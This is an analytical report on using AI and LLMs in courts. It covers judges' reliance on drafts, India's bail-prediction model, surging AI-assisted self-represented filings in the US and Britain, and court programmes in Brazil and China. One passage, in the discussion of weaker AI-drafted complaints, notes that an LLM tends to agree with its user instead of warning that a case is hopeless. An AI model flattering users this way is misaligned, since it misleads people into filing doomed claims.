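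It is also hard to tell whether a judge was right to follow the score, because when someone is jailed before trial, the court never finds out whether that person would have returned to court. *Triage Score* (2026) addresses this problem with data from another randomised trial of the same score, in Utah. It compares the judge alone, the judge with the score and the score alone, and takes account of the written police statements that the judges read. Courts should make the same three-way comparison for newer tools, because a judge with a tool can do worse than either alone.

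### Would judges follow an LLM's draft?

An LLM can give a judge several pages of reasons and an order ready to sign, whereas a risk score is just a number. As of late 2026, no published experiment seems to have given judges LLM drafts with randomly chosen outcomes and counted how many they signed. The nearest evidence is the trial of the Default Assistant, in which law students caught most of the tool's mistakes. But that tool answered only narrow questions, so a full draft ruling could well be harder to resist.

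Other experiments have put an LLM in the judge's place. *Judge AI* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a task that Spamann and Klöhn had earlier given to professional judges and law students, varying how sympathetic the defendant was and what the precedents said. The judges were more likely than the students to help a sympathetic defendant and less likely to follow precedent. GPT-4o behaved like the students, and a follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), found that other leading LLMs did too.

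The follow-up repeated a second experiment, about an accident claim involving the laws of Kansas, which limits damages, and Nebraska, which doesn't. The judges again paid little attention to the law, but this time neither they nor GPT favoured the more sympathetic party.

If judges accept LLM drafts, rulings may follow the letter of the law more closely. Suppose a tenant falls two months behind on rent while she is in hospital, and the precedents favour eviction. Her judge might find a reason to give her another month, but an LLM may draft the eviction order. Stricter rulings would be fairer to landlords whose judges bend the rules, and to tenants who are less good at winning sympathy. But they would be a loss where the law deliberately leaves room for mercy, as in many bail decisions. These experiments can't show how often rulings would change in this way, because no judge in them saw the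 LLM's answer.

Courts could put a number on the fourth test of distortion, whether the judge still decides, with an afternoon's experiment at a judicial academy. Suppose 200 judges read the file in the cloth supplier's case, which is close. Half also receive a draft that finds for the supplier, and half an equally good draft that finds for the tailor. If 60 judges in the first group rule for the supplier but only 40 in the second do, the draft determined the ruling for at least about 20 in every 100 judges.

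The academy should also include drafts with clear mistakes. Williams points out that sensible reliance on a tool involves both how often people accept its correct output and how often they catch its incorrect output. A judge who rejects every draft lets none of the tool's mistakes through but saves no time.

### Predicting bail

Outcome prediction is riskier than clerical help, even when both tools are equally accurate, because predictions are harder to check. If a tool reports that an annexure is missing, a clerk can look for it. But nobody can check a predicted bail decision that way before the judge decides, and a judge who relies on the prediction makes it come true.

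Srivastava, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *IBPS*, collected 150,430 bail judgments from five Indian High Courts and trained an LLM on most of them. Their Indian Bail Prediction System receives the facts, the charges, both sides' arguments and details such as the applicant's health and criminal record. It predicts whether the court will grant bail and writes out reasons.

The system's supporters have a good case. Srivastava and colleagues describe bail decisions as slow, subjective and inconsistent, and want the system to speed up routine applications while leaving the decision to the judge. In the cases where they could calculate the time between arrest and judgment, half the people had waited more than 100 days, and the average was 255. Yet 77% of applications for regular bail succeeded, so the court was willing to release most of the people who waited. If two men with clean records face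 the same theft charge, and one goes home while the other stays in jail because his judge is stricter, the system could help the second man by warning the judge that similar applicants usually get bail.

The system's best version was right 79% of the time. About 74% of all applications in the collection succeeded, so a program that always answered "granted" would be right nearly as often, if the test cases had a similar mix. The system's F1 score, which is lowered by both false alarms and misses, was only 0.55 out of 1. This suggests that the system was much worse at recognising the rarer outcomes, such as refusals.

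Even the 79% may be higher than the software would achieve in real use. The researchers used an LLM to extract the facts and arguments from finished judgments. A judge who has decided to grant bail will tend to write more about the points in its favour, so the extracted facts may hint at the result. In a new case, the software would have only the application and the police file. The law would also be different, because in July 2024 India replaced the criminal codes used in the project.

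Whether a prediction brings earlier release depends on how the court uses it. Suppose 1,000 people in jail apply for bail, each currently waits 100 days for a hearing, and the court would grant 740 of the applications. A model with 79% accuracy marks 700 applications as likely to succeed, and the court hears those after ten days. If the court has no extra hearing time, the average wait stays at 100 days, so the other 300 people wait an average of 310 days.

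| Applicants | Number | Wait now | Wait with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked likely, would get bail | 615 | 100 days | 10 days |
| Marked likely, would not get bail | 85 | 100 days | 10 days |
| Not marked, would get bail | 125 | 100 days | 310 days |
| Not marked, would not get bail | 175 | 100 days | 310 days |

The 615 people in the first row spend about 55,000 fewer days in jail in total, and the 125 in the third row spend about 26,000 more. The net gain is large, but it comes from keeping those 125 people in jail for seven extra months because they resemble people whom judges refused bail in the past. A court could avoid most of this harm by setting a maximum wait and adding hearing time for the people the model delays. It should also never show the judge a predicted refusal. More than half the applications in the collection were for anticipatory bail, which people seek before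 an arrest, so earlier release does not apply to them.

### Learning from past mistakes

A bail model's accuracy is the share of cases in which it agrees with past judges, and those judges may have been wrong. Suppose judges in one district have long refused bail to migrant labourers because the labourers know no local property owner who will guarantee their return to court. A model trained on those orders will learn to predict refusal for migrant labourers and score well for it. If its developers corrected this, its measured accuracy would fall.

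The error could also grow. Once judges follow the predictions, their new refusals become training data for the next version, which will assign refusal an even higher probability.

In the data, applicants with a criminal record got bail 51% of the time, compared with 75% for those without one, but a record can be a lawful reason for caution. Applicants aged 18 to 30 got bail 68% of the time, compared with 84% for those over 65, which could reflect the charges they faced, their health or prejudice. The data has no separate field for caste, religion or income, so it would be difficult to check whether the model treats poor or Dalit applicants worse.

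Better LLMs won't solve this problem. A newer model would probably predict past judges' decisions more accurately, including the mistaken ones. It could also generate more convincing arguments for those mistakes.

Accuracy figures can also mislead when a system is given the judgment whose outcome it predicts. *Vichara* (Nair and Anish, 2026) describes a system for predicting appeals that uses general LLMs without training them on case outcomes. The best LLM correctly identified whether an appeal had succeeded in 82% of 3,044 decided cases, and in 80% of a second set of 56. But the system reads the judgment, extracts the court's decision on each issue and compares it with what the appellant wanted. When the researchers removed this extraction step, accuracy on the smaller set fell to about 72%. A pending appeal has no findings to extract, so these results are little evidence of how well the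 system would predict one.

Nair and Anish suggest that such systems could help courts decide which appeals to hear first, but they did not test the ability this would require. Vichara could be more useful for explaining finished judgments to the public. Three advocates gave its best explanations 4.96 out of 5 for how well they connected the facts to the outcome. But the LLM writes each explanation to fit the outcome it has already predicted, so its explanation of a wrong prediction may be just as coherent. A rule against automated decisions would not stop a busy judge from signing that explanation.

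### When only one side turns up

The danger is greatest in default cases, where the defendant never responds, because there is no opposing lawyer who might notice that an AI summary has left out a payment or that a draft relies on the wrong law. The software also has only the claimant's papers as input, so every sentence of its summary can be accurate while the summary omits facts the defendant could have raised.

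Past decisions are an especially poor guide here. In the sample of default requests from Los Angeles, the court refused none on the grounds that Worledge and colleagues checked. A model that always predicted "grant" would have matched the court perfectly on those grounds, but it would also have approved the defective requests.

Automation also helps those who sue often. A lender that files 5,000 claims a year can spread the cost of software across all of them and learn which wording gets through the court's checks, while a borrower with one case can do neither. Faster processing widens this advantage, because delay sometimes gives an absent defendant time to find out about the claim. Suppose that 100 borrowers never receive their summons, and that 30 of them would hear about the case from a neighbour or a former landlord within six months, but only five within two weeks. If the court cuts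 the time to judgment from six months to two weeks, 25 people lose their chance to answer.

The same technology could protect borrowers. Judges in Senegal were allowed to throw out a claim with poor evidence at the first hearing, and a court could use software to find such claims among a lender's 5,000. It could return them for correction, keep their original filing dates, and have a person check the evidence and the delivery of the summons before granting any of the rest. If a claim were returned by mistake, the lender would have to file another form, but a borrower could lose part of her wages to a mistaken judgment.

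## Will litigants who use AI refill the queue?

People who sue can use the same technology as the courts. Suppose the cloth supplier has a second customer, who owes her 15,000 rupees. A lawyer would charge 10,000 to recover it, so she normally writes off debts of that size. With an LLM, she can draft the claim herself in an evening. Her claim is valid, and it adds a case to the queue.

If AI drafting helps litigants file more cases, the increase could easily undo what a court gains from its own software. In the invented court with 10,000 pending cases, software raised decisions by 10%, to 2,090 a year, but a 5% rise in filings, from 2,000 to 2,100, was enough to make the backlog grow again. If filings kept rising by 5% a year, the backlog would reach about 11,150 after five years, compared with 12,100 without the software. The software would still have helped, but the backlog would be larger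 than when the court bought it.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives a formula for the time that extra capacity buys. The work is the number of cases multiplied by the time each one takes. If it grows at a steady rate g each year, multiplying capacity by k delays the point at which the work outgrows it by:

years gained = ln(k) ÷ ln(1 + g)

If a court doubles its capacity but its work grows by 30% a year, the growth uses up the added capacity in only 2.6 years. At 5% growth, the invented court's 10% improvement lasts just under two years. These figures come from a theoretical model, and filings can't grow at a steady rate forever because people have only so many disputes. But a court that buys a tool once should expect the benefit to shrink.

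Faster courts can attract more cases even without AI. In the Kenyan trial, filings rose when courts sped up, though the extra cases did not congest them.

### Self-represented plaintiffs in American courts

The best evidence on AI and filings comes from the US federal courts. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) analysed more than 4.5 million civil cases filed since 2005, excluding those brought by prisoners. For nearly two decades, about 11% of cases involved a self-represented (pro se) litigant. The share rose to 14.5% in the 2024 fiscal year and 16.8% in 2025. The number of pro se cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490.

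Nearly all the growth came from people who sued without a lawyer, while the number of people defending themselves fell slightly. The increase was concentrated in the kinds of cases people had often brought alone before, such as civil rights and foreclosure disputes, and was almost absent from fields like patents. In all but six states, self-represented filings in 2025 exceeded their highest annual total before ChatGPT.

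These cases also generated more paperwork. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, which are the motions, replies, orders and other items logged in a case file. They had full data for 54 of the 94 federal trial courts. In the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases produced 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before ChatGPT. Most of the increase came from the larger number of cases, but entries per case also rose 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3. Cases with lawyers had 23% more entries, probably in part because lawyers use LLMs too. Entries are only a rough measure of a judge's work, since a scheduling notice may take a minute and a contested motion a day.

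So far the courts have kept up. About the same share of self-represented cases ended within 180 days as before the pandemic, so judges were finishing roughly twice as many. They may have given each case less scrutiny, as American appeal judges seem to have done when deportation cases flooded their courts after 2001.

To check whether litigants were using AI, Shah and Levy ran 1,600 complaints (the documents that open a case), 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026, through a commercial detector called Pangram. It flagged one of the 800 filed before 2023, then 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. With only 200 complaints a year, the true figure for 2026 could plausibly be from 13% to 24%. The 18% is not an estimate of how many self-represented people use AI, because the sample includes lawyers' complaints and the archive it came from has too few by self-represented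 people.

### How much did total filings grow?

A backlog depends on all the cases that arrive, so the growth in self-represented cases alone can overstate the problem. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found that self-represented plaintiffs filed 54.7% more cases per quarter after ChatGPT's release, but total filings rose by only 2.9%, from 36,697 a quarter to 37,765. Cases with lawyers fell by 3.2%. Some plaintiffs who would have hired a lawyer may have filed alone instead, which would add no cases, though Cohen-Sasson found no clear evidence of this shift.

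Shah and Levy report a much larger increase of 14.4%. One reason is that they compare 2025 alone with the average for 2005 to 2022, while Cohen-Sasson averages over the whole period since ChatGPT's release, including the early months when little had changed. Shah and Levy also count a wider set of cases. Self-represented filings account for 59% of their increase, so even in their data much of the growth came from parties with lawyers.

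The difference matters a great deal for a court that has just become 10% faster. The table applies each figure to the invented court, and the last row also assumes each case takes slightly longer.

| What changes | Filed per year | Decided per year | Change in backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filings rise 2.9% | 2,058 | 2,090 | −32 |
| Filings rise 14.4% | 2,288 | 2,090 | +198 |
| Filings rise 2.9% and each case takes 5% longer | 2,058 | 1,990 | +68 |

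Longer filings can therefore refill the queue even when the number of cases hardly changes.

### Are the new cases weaker?

Cohen-Sasson also examined 12,842 self-represented complaints in civil rights and a mixed category called "other statutory" cases. He or she flagged a complaint as probably AI-written if it had a high combined score for even sentence lengths, varied vocabulary and frequent use of words common in LLM output. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored high, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted that share. Among recent complaints written freely rather than on a court form, this left 13.9% as probably AI-written.

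The flagged complaints looked more professional, citing about six legal authorities per 1,000 words compared with 4.4 in the others. But judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. The flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant had answered (47.8% against 39.0%). Few cases in either group reached a judgment for one side. Of those that did, plaintiffs won three of 47 in the flagged group and 28 of 333 in the other.

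Cohen-Sasson suggests several explanations. An LLM easily produces fluent paragraphs full of citations, but American judges want specific facts that make the claim plausible. Easier drafting may also lead people to file weaker cases. A lawyer might warn a client that a case is hopeless, but an LLM tends to agree with its user.

But the gap in dismissals may be partly an artefact. The comparison covers only cases that have ended. AI use rose steeply, so the flagged complaints are on average more recent, and a recent case that has already ended is more likely to have ended in a quick dismissal. A case filed in 2023 that settled after 18 months appears in the figures, but a similar one filed in mid-2025 does not. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that unfinished cases are a problem but doesn't adjust for the difference in age.

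Shah and Levy handled this better by following each case for 180 days. They found that the mix of outcomes for self-represented litigants barely changed. Among cases that ended within that time, judges dismissed about 60% before ChatGPT and 63% afterwards, while settlements rose from 20% to 23% and outright losses fell from 19% to 13%. But these figures cover only cases that end quickly, and they don't separate complaints written with AI from the rest.

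### Did AI cause the increase?

Neither study can prove that AI caused the increase. Everyone gained access to ChatGPT on the same day, so there is no comparison group of courts or litigants without it. Shah and Levy rely on how unusual the increase is after so many stable years, and state that they do not identify a causal effect.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations. American households were falling behind on their debts, and federal agencies had cut back on enforcing consumer and civil rights law, which left people to sue for themselves. The paper also points out that self-represented filings grew after the 2008 financial crisis, long before LLMs.

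The argument about enforcement is serious because the largest jump came in 2025, when those cuts happened. The argument about debt is weaker. According to the reply, people who fall behind on debts get sued, but that would add self-represented defendants, and the growth was in plaintiffs.

The reply also questions the reliability of AI detectors, which have wrongly flagged text by non-native English speakers. Shah and Levy's check on older complaints largely answers this, since the detector flagged only one in 800. But most of those complaints probably came from lawyers, so the check is weaker evidence about errors on other people's writing. AI probably contributed a substantial part of the increase, given the increase's timing, spread across the country and concentration in simple cases, but nobody can measure how much.

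Georgetown's stronger objection is to calling these litigants a burden. They have always done badly in court, but by Shah and Levy's own figures they now lose a little less often and settle a little more. The reply leaves out the rise in dismissals, which offsets half of the fall in losses. Even so, settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. If most of those plaintiffs received something, many more people are now getting a remedy, although each plaintiff's odds have hardly changed.

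One of the new plaintiffs is Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager who wanted to sue four universities for racial discrimination after they rejected his son. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports that he approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations, and none took the case. He and his son drafted the complaints with AI, and one partly survived the university's motion to dismiss. Whether or not he wins, his claim was missing from the shorter queue that courts had before litigants used AI.

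### What free legal search did in India

Nobody seems to have counted AI-drafted filings in India, but an earlier technology also made it cheaper to use the law there. In 2008, Sushant Sinha launched Indian Kanoon, a free search engine for statutes and judgments. He added High Court judgments in waves over the next few years. *Impact of free legal search on rule of law* (Bhupatiraju, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses those waves to estimate the search engine's effect on district courts in 25 states and territories between 2005 and 2015.

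| Measure in district courts | Average | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Cases filed per state each month | 13,247 | +6,929 (52%) |
| Cases decided per state each month | 9,183 | +8,256 (90%) |
| Cases pending for over a year, per state | 386,713 | +105,593 (27%), borderline significance |
| Pending cases divided by monthly decisions | 24.4 | −2.2, not significant |
| Share of cases appealed to a High Court | 0.7% | +0.1 points, not significant |

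The researchers conclude that free legal information brought more people to court without making the courts less efficient. They also found that the share of decided appeals in which High Courts overturned the original ruling fell by 13 percentage points from an average of 25%, which suggests that quality did not suffer.

These results deserve considerable doubt. The 27% rise in old cases is large, though the researchers call it marginal. The estimate for duration is so imprecise that the time needed to clear the pending cases could have nearly doubled or fallen almost to zero. It is also hard to believe that a search engine led judges to decide 90% more cases without more colleagues or more hours.

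The study's design may explain the odd result. By April 2011, Indian Kanoon covered the High Courts for 24 of the 25 states and territories, leaving only one for comparison. The estimated effects were largest two to four years after each launch, when the researchers relied most on that one state or territory. Courts were also computerising their records during these years, and cases that ended before a court had computers may never have entered the database, which would make the number of decisions seem to rise. The researchers reply that record-keeping improved similarly across the country, but with only one place for comparison, even a small difference could greatly affect the estimates.

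In High Courts, by contrast, filings fell by about 1,200 a month per court, perhaps because people could see which cases belonged elsewhere. But decisions also fell, and old cases rose by 28%. The study gives some reason to think that cheaper legal information changes who sues and where, but little reason to think that courts can handle the extra cases without more delay.

### Britain's employment tribunals

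Employment tribunals, which hear disputes between workers and employers in Britain, already have a fast-growing queue. The Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports that they received 14,000 claims by individual workers in April to June 2026, 28% more than a year earlier. They disposed of 6,100, a fall of 6% and equal to about 44% of the number received. The number of open claims rose by 51%, to 70,000.

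The gap between claims received and closed widened by about 3,450 compared with the same quarter of 2025, and nearly nine-tenths of that came from the increase in filings. But a year earlier, the tribunals were already closing only about 60% as many claims as they received. They had also tried to recruit 36 judges and found the equivalent of 25.5, according to didlaw's *The latest news from the National Employment Tribunal User Group* (2026).

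Employment judges blame AI more for the complexity of claims than for their number. At a meeting in March 2026, they shared the view that AI was "likely behind" more complex claims and inflated estimates of loss, according to minutes quoted in Irish Legal News' *Britain*. At the same meeting, Barry Clarke, president of the employment tribunals in England and Wales, called the evidence anecdotal and saw no obvious explanation for the rise in claims, according to EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026). The Scottish Legal News headline *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* therefore goes further than the judges did. Levitt (2026), a minister, told Parliament in *Employment Tribunals Service* that the government had made no formal assessment of AI's effect on the caseload.

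The judges' most striking example is interim relief, an order that an employer reinstate a dismissed worker or keep paying them until the case ends. Scottish Legal News reports that there used to be about 20 applications a year, and that most tribunal offices now receive about 20 a month. *Interim relief*, by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, found that published decisions on these applications had only trebled since 2023. Both figures could be right if most applicants withdraw or settle before a decision, but the judges' figure is an estimate rather than an official count. These applications are urgent, so each one can delay an ordinary hearing.

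The Employment Rights Act 2025 will soon make AI's share even harder to isolate. The government expects the Act to bring 17% more cases to tribunals and the conciliation service, according to Osborne Clarke's *Employment and pensions*.

### Whom would each remedy shut out?

Online forms that ask for specific facts are the gentlest response. A form for unpaid invoices could ask for the date, the amount and a copy of each one, and leave a short box for anything else. The judge would get the necessary facts, and the form would have no room for 20 pages of LLM-generated citations. Forms don't reduce the number of cases, though. Before ChatGPT, about 63% of the federal cases that Shah and Levy class as simple were already in categories with a standard form, and filings in the simple categories still rose afterwards. Online forms also exclude people without internet access unless the court keeps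 a help desk or accepts paper, and they work badly for unusual claims.

Early screening removes hopeless cases before the other side spends money on them, but it can also remove good cases that are badly presented. An Ohio defence lawyer told Law360 Pulse about a woman who filed five or six very long versions of her complaint, apparently written with AI. The court struck out most of them and then ended her case. Her opponent's lawyer thought she would have recovered something with a lawyer of her own. A judge could instead have told her to file five pages of facts and given her one more attempt.

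Britain's employment tribunals are trying limits of this kind. New guidance, *Applications for interim relief* (Employment Tribunals, 2026), lets them restrict the documents and written arguments they consider in these applications, EconoTimes reports. The guidance also directs judges to be stricter about granting relief, according to *UK employment tribunals tighten interim relief rules amid AI-driven surge in claims* (Dino, 2026). A page limit is harder on a worker who can't tell which of 40 emails matters than on someone who can summarise. An LLM could help that worker if asked for a shorter draft instead of a longer one.

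Fees reduce filings, but they deter people who can't afford them rather than people with weak claims. From 2013, workers in Britain had to pay up to £1,200 to take a claim through an employment tribunal, and claims fell by about two-thirds. The UK Supreme Court struck the fees down in 2017 because they kept people from enforcing their rights. It noted that the share of claims that succeeded had fallen rather than risen. In the American federal courts, a $405 fee has not stopped the recent growth in self-represented filings. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%, so most of the new plaintiffs probably paid. A higher fee would deter a labourer with a good claim for unpaid wages long before it deterred those plaintiffs.

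Of these measures, only caps on filings limit growth directly. Naito proposes scoring each submission on things a computer can count, such as its length, and capping the total that reviewers accept. Anyone over the cap could still get in by waiting. For a court, this would partly defeat the purpose, because people would wait outside the official queue and be left out of the backlog figures. A cap on each filer would be fairer. A limit of 50 claims a month would not affect the supplier but would slow down a lender that files 5,000 a year. It could also block a trade union that sues for 300 unpaid workers at once, so the court would need exceptions for group claims.

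Courts can also use AI to read what litigants' AI has written. Shah and Levy suggest relaxing the rules against American federal judges using AI to draft opinions, or creating a new court that handles the simplest cases mostly with AI. Software could at least extract the facts from an 80-page complaint and show the judge where they appear. Litigants are most at risk if their only good argument is on page 63 and the summary omits it. And if each side's software answers the other's, both may file more because they expect a machine to read it. Lawyers can add to the volume of filings as much as anyone. *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a Florida appeal court complained in September 2026 that abusive AI filing "clogs dockets". The court's ruling criticised a lawyer, who denied using AI.

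Governments could cut some filings without shutting anyone out by making fewer wrong decisions. People lodged 46,000 appeals over British welfare benefits in April–June 2026, 55% more than in the same quarter a year earlier. The official statistics don't record whether AI played any part. Claimants won 60% of the appeals that tribunals decided at a hearing that quarter. Most of them had appealed before the surge, so it is too early to know whether the newer appeals are weaker. If the newer appeals succeed even half as often, a fee or cap that turned away 10,000 of them would leave about 3,000 people without money that the law entitles them to.

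## What have national programmes in Brazil, China, Germany and England achieved?

Brazil's courts received about 40.7 million new cases in 2025, 61% more than in 2009, while the number of judges grew by 18%, according to Correio Braziliense's *Muitos processos para poucos juízes* (2026). New cases per judge therefore rose by about 36%. In *Justiça em Números 2025* (2025), the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees nearly all of Brazil's courts, counted 4,300 pending cases per judge at the end of 2024, compared with 145 in Europe.

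Brazil, China, Germany and England have all turned to AI to help with queues of court cases. Their programmes can be compared on what was holding cases up, what the tool does about it, what changed, and who measured the change. Most of the published figures come from the people who built or bought the tools.

### VICTOR and Brazil's Supreme Court

Brazil's Supreme Court used to spend a lot of staff time on appeals that raised questions it had already answered. It hears an ordinary constitutional appeal only if the question matters beyond the case. Once the court settles such a question, the question becomes a numbered theme, and the court sends later appeals on that theme back to the lower courts, which apply the ruling. But somebody first has to read each appeal to see whether it fits a theme.

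VICTOR, which Brazil's Supreme Court (STF) began developing with the University of Brasília in 2018, reads the file and suggests a theme. A newer tool, VitórIA, groups appeals on the same subject so that the court can spot questions it has not yet settled. It helped the court create 32 new themes, according to *Prestação de Contas da Gestão* (2025), a report by the STF and the CNJ on their own work.

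The most repeated claim about VICTOR is that it cut the time to sort an appeal from 44 minutes to 5 seconds. Burgos (2026), in *Inteligência artificial generativa e a redação de ementas no Supremo Tribunal Federal*, takes this figure from a law journal article by Prado and Andrade (2022). That article relies on secondary data from the Supreme Court and the CNJ, so the figure is not an independent measurement.

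Even if the figure is right, it covers only one step. Sorting 10,000 appeals at 44 minutes each takes about 7,300 hours, or a year's work for four people. That time is well worth saving, but if an appeal then waits eight months for a judge, the person who filed it still gets an answer less than an hour sooner. The 5-second figure also excludes the time someone needs to check VICTOR's suggestion. If VICTOR puts a pensioner's appeal under the wrong theme and nobody notices, a lower court will apply a ruling that has nothing to do with her case.

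The Supreme Court had 19,118 pending cases in September 2025, the fewest since 1993 and 18.8% fewer than two years before. In its report, the court credits better management of appeals by its president's office, faster recognition of new themes, and the judges' own productivity. VICTOR and VitórIA may well have helped with the first two, but the court does not estimate by how much. Two outside studies examined the tools but did not test how much time they save. FGV (2025), a Brazilian university, surveyed the courts' AI systems and visited several courts to learn how staff train and run them, and Coelho (2025) examined how open the Supreme Court has been about VICTOR.

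In any case, the Supreme Court has only about 0.02% of Brazil's pending cases.

### Why Brazil's backlog fell

Brazil had 80.6 million pending cases at the end of 2024. During that year the courts received 39.4 million cases and closed 44.8 million, a clearance rate of nearly 114%. The National Council of Justice (CNJ) reports that the backlog fell by 3.5 million, the largest fall on record. The true fall may be larger, because the CNJ's percentages for each branch of the judiciary imply a drop of about 5 million, including 3.5 million in the state courts alone.

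AI probably contributed little to either figure. The Supreme Court and the CNJ credit a set of measures to reduce litigation, the biggest of which dealt with tax enforcement. Brazilian governments, including those of many small towns, had filed millions of cases to collect unpaid taxes, often for small sums from people nobody could find. The tax cases that ended in 2024 had lasted seven years and seven months on average, compared with one year and seven months for all other cases.

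The Supreme Court ruled that judges could close small tax cases that were going nowhere, and the CNJ turned the ruling into instructions. Judges were to close a case if:

- the debt was no more than 10,000 reais,
- nothing useful had happened for over a year, and
- the court had not served the debtor or had not seized any property.

Before they could sue, governments also had to register the debt publicly with a notary, which damages the debtor's credit. Courts closed about 13 million tax cases between October 2023 and July 2025. The number of pending cases fell from 26.9 million at the end of 2023 to 17.8 million, and new tax cases fell by 37% in 2024.

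Those 9.1 million cases may account for the whole fall in Brazil's backlog since 2023. Brasil 247's *Fachin defende uso de IA no Judiciário* (2026) reports that the chief justice, Edson Fachin, cited a figure of 75 million cases in June 2026 while defending the use of AI in court. If that is the pending total, the backlog has shrunk by about 9 million since the end of 2023. Unless tax cases have fallen further, about 57 million of the pending cases are of other kinds, the same as before.

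As part of the continuing clean-up, the CNJ and the federal government's tax lawyers have identified 150,000 tax cases "without an owner" that had been unresolved for more than 15 years, and have sent another 500,000 for closure, according to Mendes (2026), in *CNJ e PGFN identificam 150 mil execuções fiscais ‘sem dono’*. Software is useful for finding such cases, but a database query can find most of them.

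This mostly didn't distort justice, because the claimant was the state and it gave up small claims that it wasn't pursuing. Towns even collected more money, with revenue from notary registration up 124%. But people who don't owe the tax are worse off, because they may now have to start a case to dispute a registered debt and clear their name, where before they could have waited for the town to sue.

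The gains have also not reached many of the people who have waited longest. Under one national target, the courts decided 30.8 million cases in 2025 and were assigned 29.9 million new ones, according to CNJ (2026). Another target was for state courts to decide every case pending for 15 years or more, but they achieved only 34% of it. Only two state courts fully met their target for old cases.

AI's contribution is just as hard to isolate at the Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for non-constitutional questions. The court's own report (STJ) lists an investment in generative AI alongside 300 temporary judges, 193 new staff and a reorganisation of the judges' offices. If the court had become faster, the temporary judges would be the most likely reason. In July 2026 its president, Herman Benjamin, was still calling the growth in cases "very worrying" (Curvello, 2026, *Presidente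 do STJ alerta para risco de inviabilidade da Corte*).

### A test of MARIA's summaries

MARIA, which Brazil's Supreme Court launched in December 2024, uses an LLM to draft summaries of an appeal's history, first analyses of some complaints, and headnotes, the official summaries at the top of rulings. The drafts appear in the court's case system rather than in a chat window, and staff correct them.

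The best outside evidence on any of the court's tools is a master's dissertation at the University of Brasília, in which Burgos tested MARIA's headnotes. The test used 17 rulings on whether laws were constitutional, all published before MARIA's launch, so people had written the official headnotes without it. Burgos had MARIA write new headnotes for these rulings, then graded its uncorrected drafts and the official versions on ten criteria.

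| | Written by people | Written by MARIA |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate overall | 9 | 2 |
| Partly adequate overall | 5 | 3 |
| Inadequate overall | 3 | 12 |
| Reports the result faithfully | 13 | 14 |
| Contains no invented facts or law | 17 | 16 |
| Clear and concise | 13 | 3 |

The overall grades understate MARIA's quality, because a serious fault on one criterion could give an otherwise good headnote a low grade. MARIA's headnotes gave the results of cases as faithfully as those written by people, with only one instance of invented content. Most of the faults were padding and misplaced details, partly because the developers chose to include too much, reasoning that staff can delete text faster than they can write it.

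But MARIA sometimes misrepresented what the judges had said, which matters a lot. A headnote can end with a thesis, a one-sentence rule for other courts to follow. In five of the 17 cases, MARIA wrote a thesis that did not reflect the core of the ruling, and in another five it wrote a reasonable one that went beyond what the judges had stated. In a different case it presented a passage from a government lawyer's opinion as the judge's own reasoning. Brazilian lawyers often cite the headnote instead of the ruling, which can run to hundreds of pages, so a wrong thesis that an editor misses could change the law that lower courts apply.

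The sample is small, and one person did the grading. Burgos concludes that MARIA makes the work more efficient, but the test compared texts and did not time the staff. A headnote also comes after the decision, so writing it faster can speed up publication but not the judgment.

Other Brazilian courts have their own AI systems, which they register and can share on Sinapses, a national platform run by the CNJ. Burgos cites CNJ research that found 147 systems on the platform and AI projects in 66% of courts. Sharing is sensible because the 27 state courts don't each need their own program for sorting tax cases. But the number of registered systems, like India's counts of scanned pages, measures activity and is no evidence that cases end sooner.

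### China's smart courts

China's judges became overloaded in the 2010s. From 2015, courts had to register almost any claim that met the formal requirements, which brought in more cases. At about the same time, a reform that made judges requalify cut their number from about 210,000 to 120,000. By 2023 the courts were receiving more than 45 million cases a year.

China's Supreme People's Court began promoting "smart courts" in 2016. The programme includes online filing, electronic files, speech recognition, software that recommends similar past cases, and automated drafting. In 2022 the South China Morning Post reported that officials at the court's information centre claimed the programme had cut judges' workload by more than a third and saved citizens 1.7 billion working hours between 2019 and 2021. These officials were assessing their own system. Much of the time saved for citizens could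 also come from filing cases by phone instead of travelling to court, and filing by phone doesn't require AI.

China has more specific results from its three internet courts, in Hangzhou, Beijing and Guangzhou, which handle disputes such as online purchases, online loans and copyright on websites. In a 2019 white paper, the Supreme People's Court reported that their cases took an average of 38 days, about half as long as under traditional procedure, and that hearings took 45 minutes, about three-fifths less. The comparison favours the internet courts, because a dispute over a faulty phone case is simpler than most lawsuits and the evidence is already on a shopping platform's servers. Still, a large reduction is plausible, because a court that can contact both sides online and get the records in seconds avoids some of the longest waits that Indian litigants face.

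Software that recommends similar cases has a different main purpose, which is consistency. Some Chinese courts have gone further and installed programs that warn when a draft judgment departs from past ones. Suppose most people convicted of stealing a motorbike got between eight and twelve months, and a judge wants to give four because the thief returned it the next day. If the software flags the sentence and the judge has to explain it to a superior, eight months is the easier choice. If the judge chooses eight, the next version of the software is trained on that sentence too, and a four-month sentence looks even more unusual.

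It is unclear how strong this pressure is in practice. The South China Morning Post reported that judges had to consult the AI in every case and explain in writing if they rejected its advice. The newspaper probably overstated the rule, since the Supreme People's Court's 2020 guidance requires a search for similar cases only in certain categories. In *Automating Fairness?* (2021), the legal scholars Rachel Stern, Benjamin Liebman, Margaret Roberts and Alice Wang found that the data behind such tools was incomplete and that many of the algorithms were untested. They warned that the tools could still weaken judges' authority. Even a bad recommendation can influence a judge if a superior can see when the judge ignores it.

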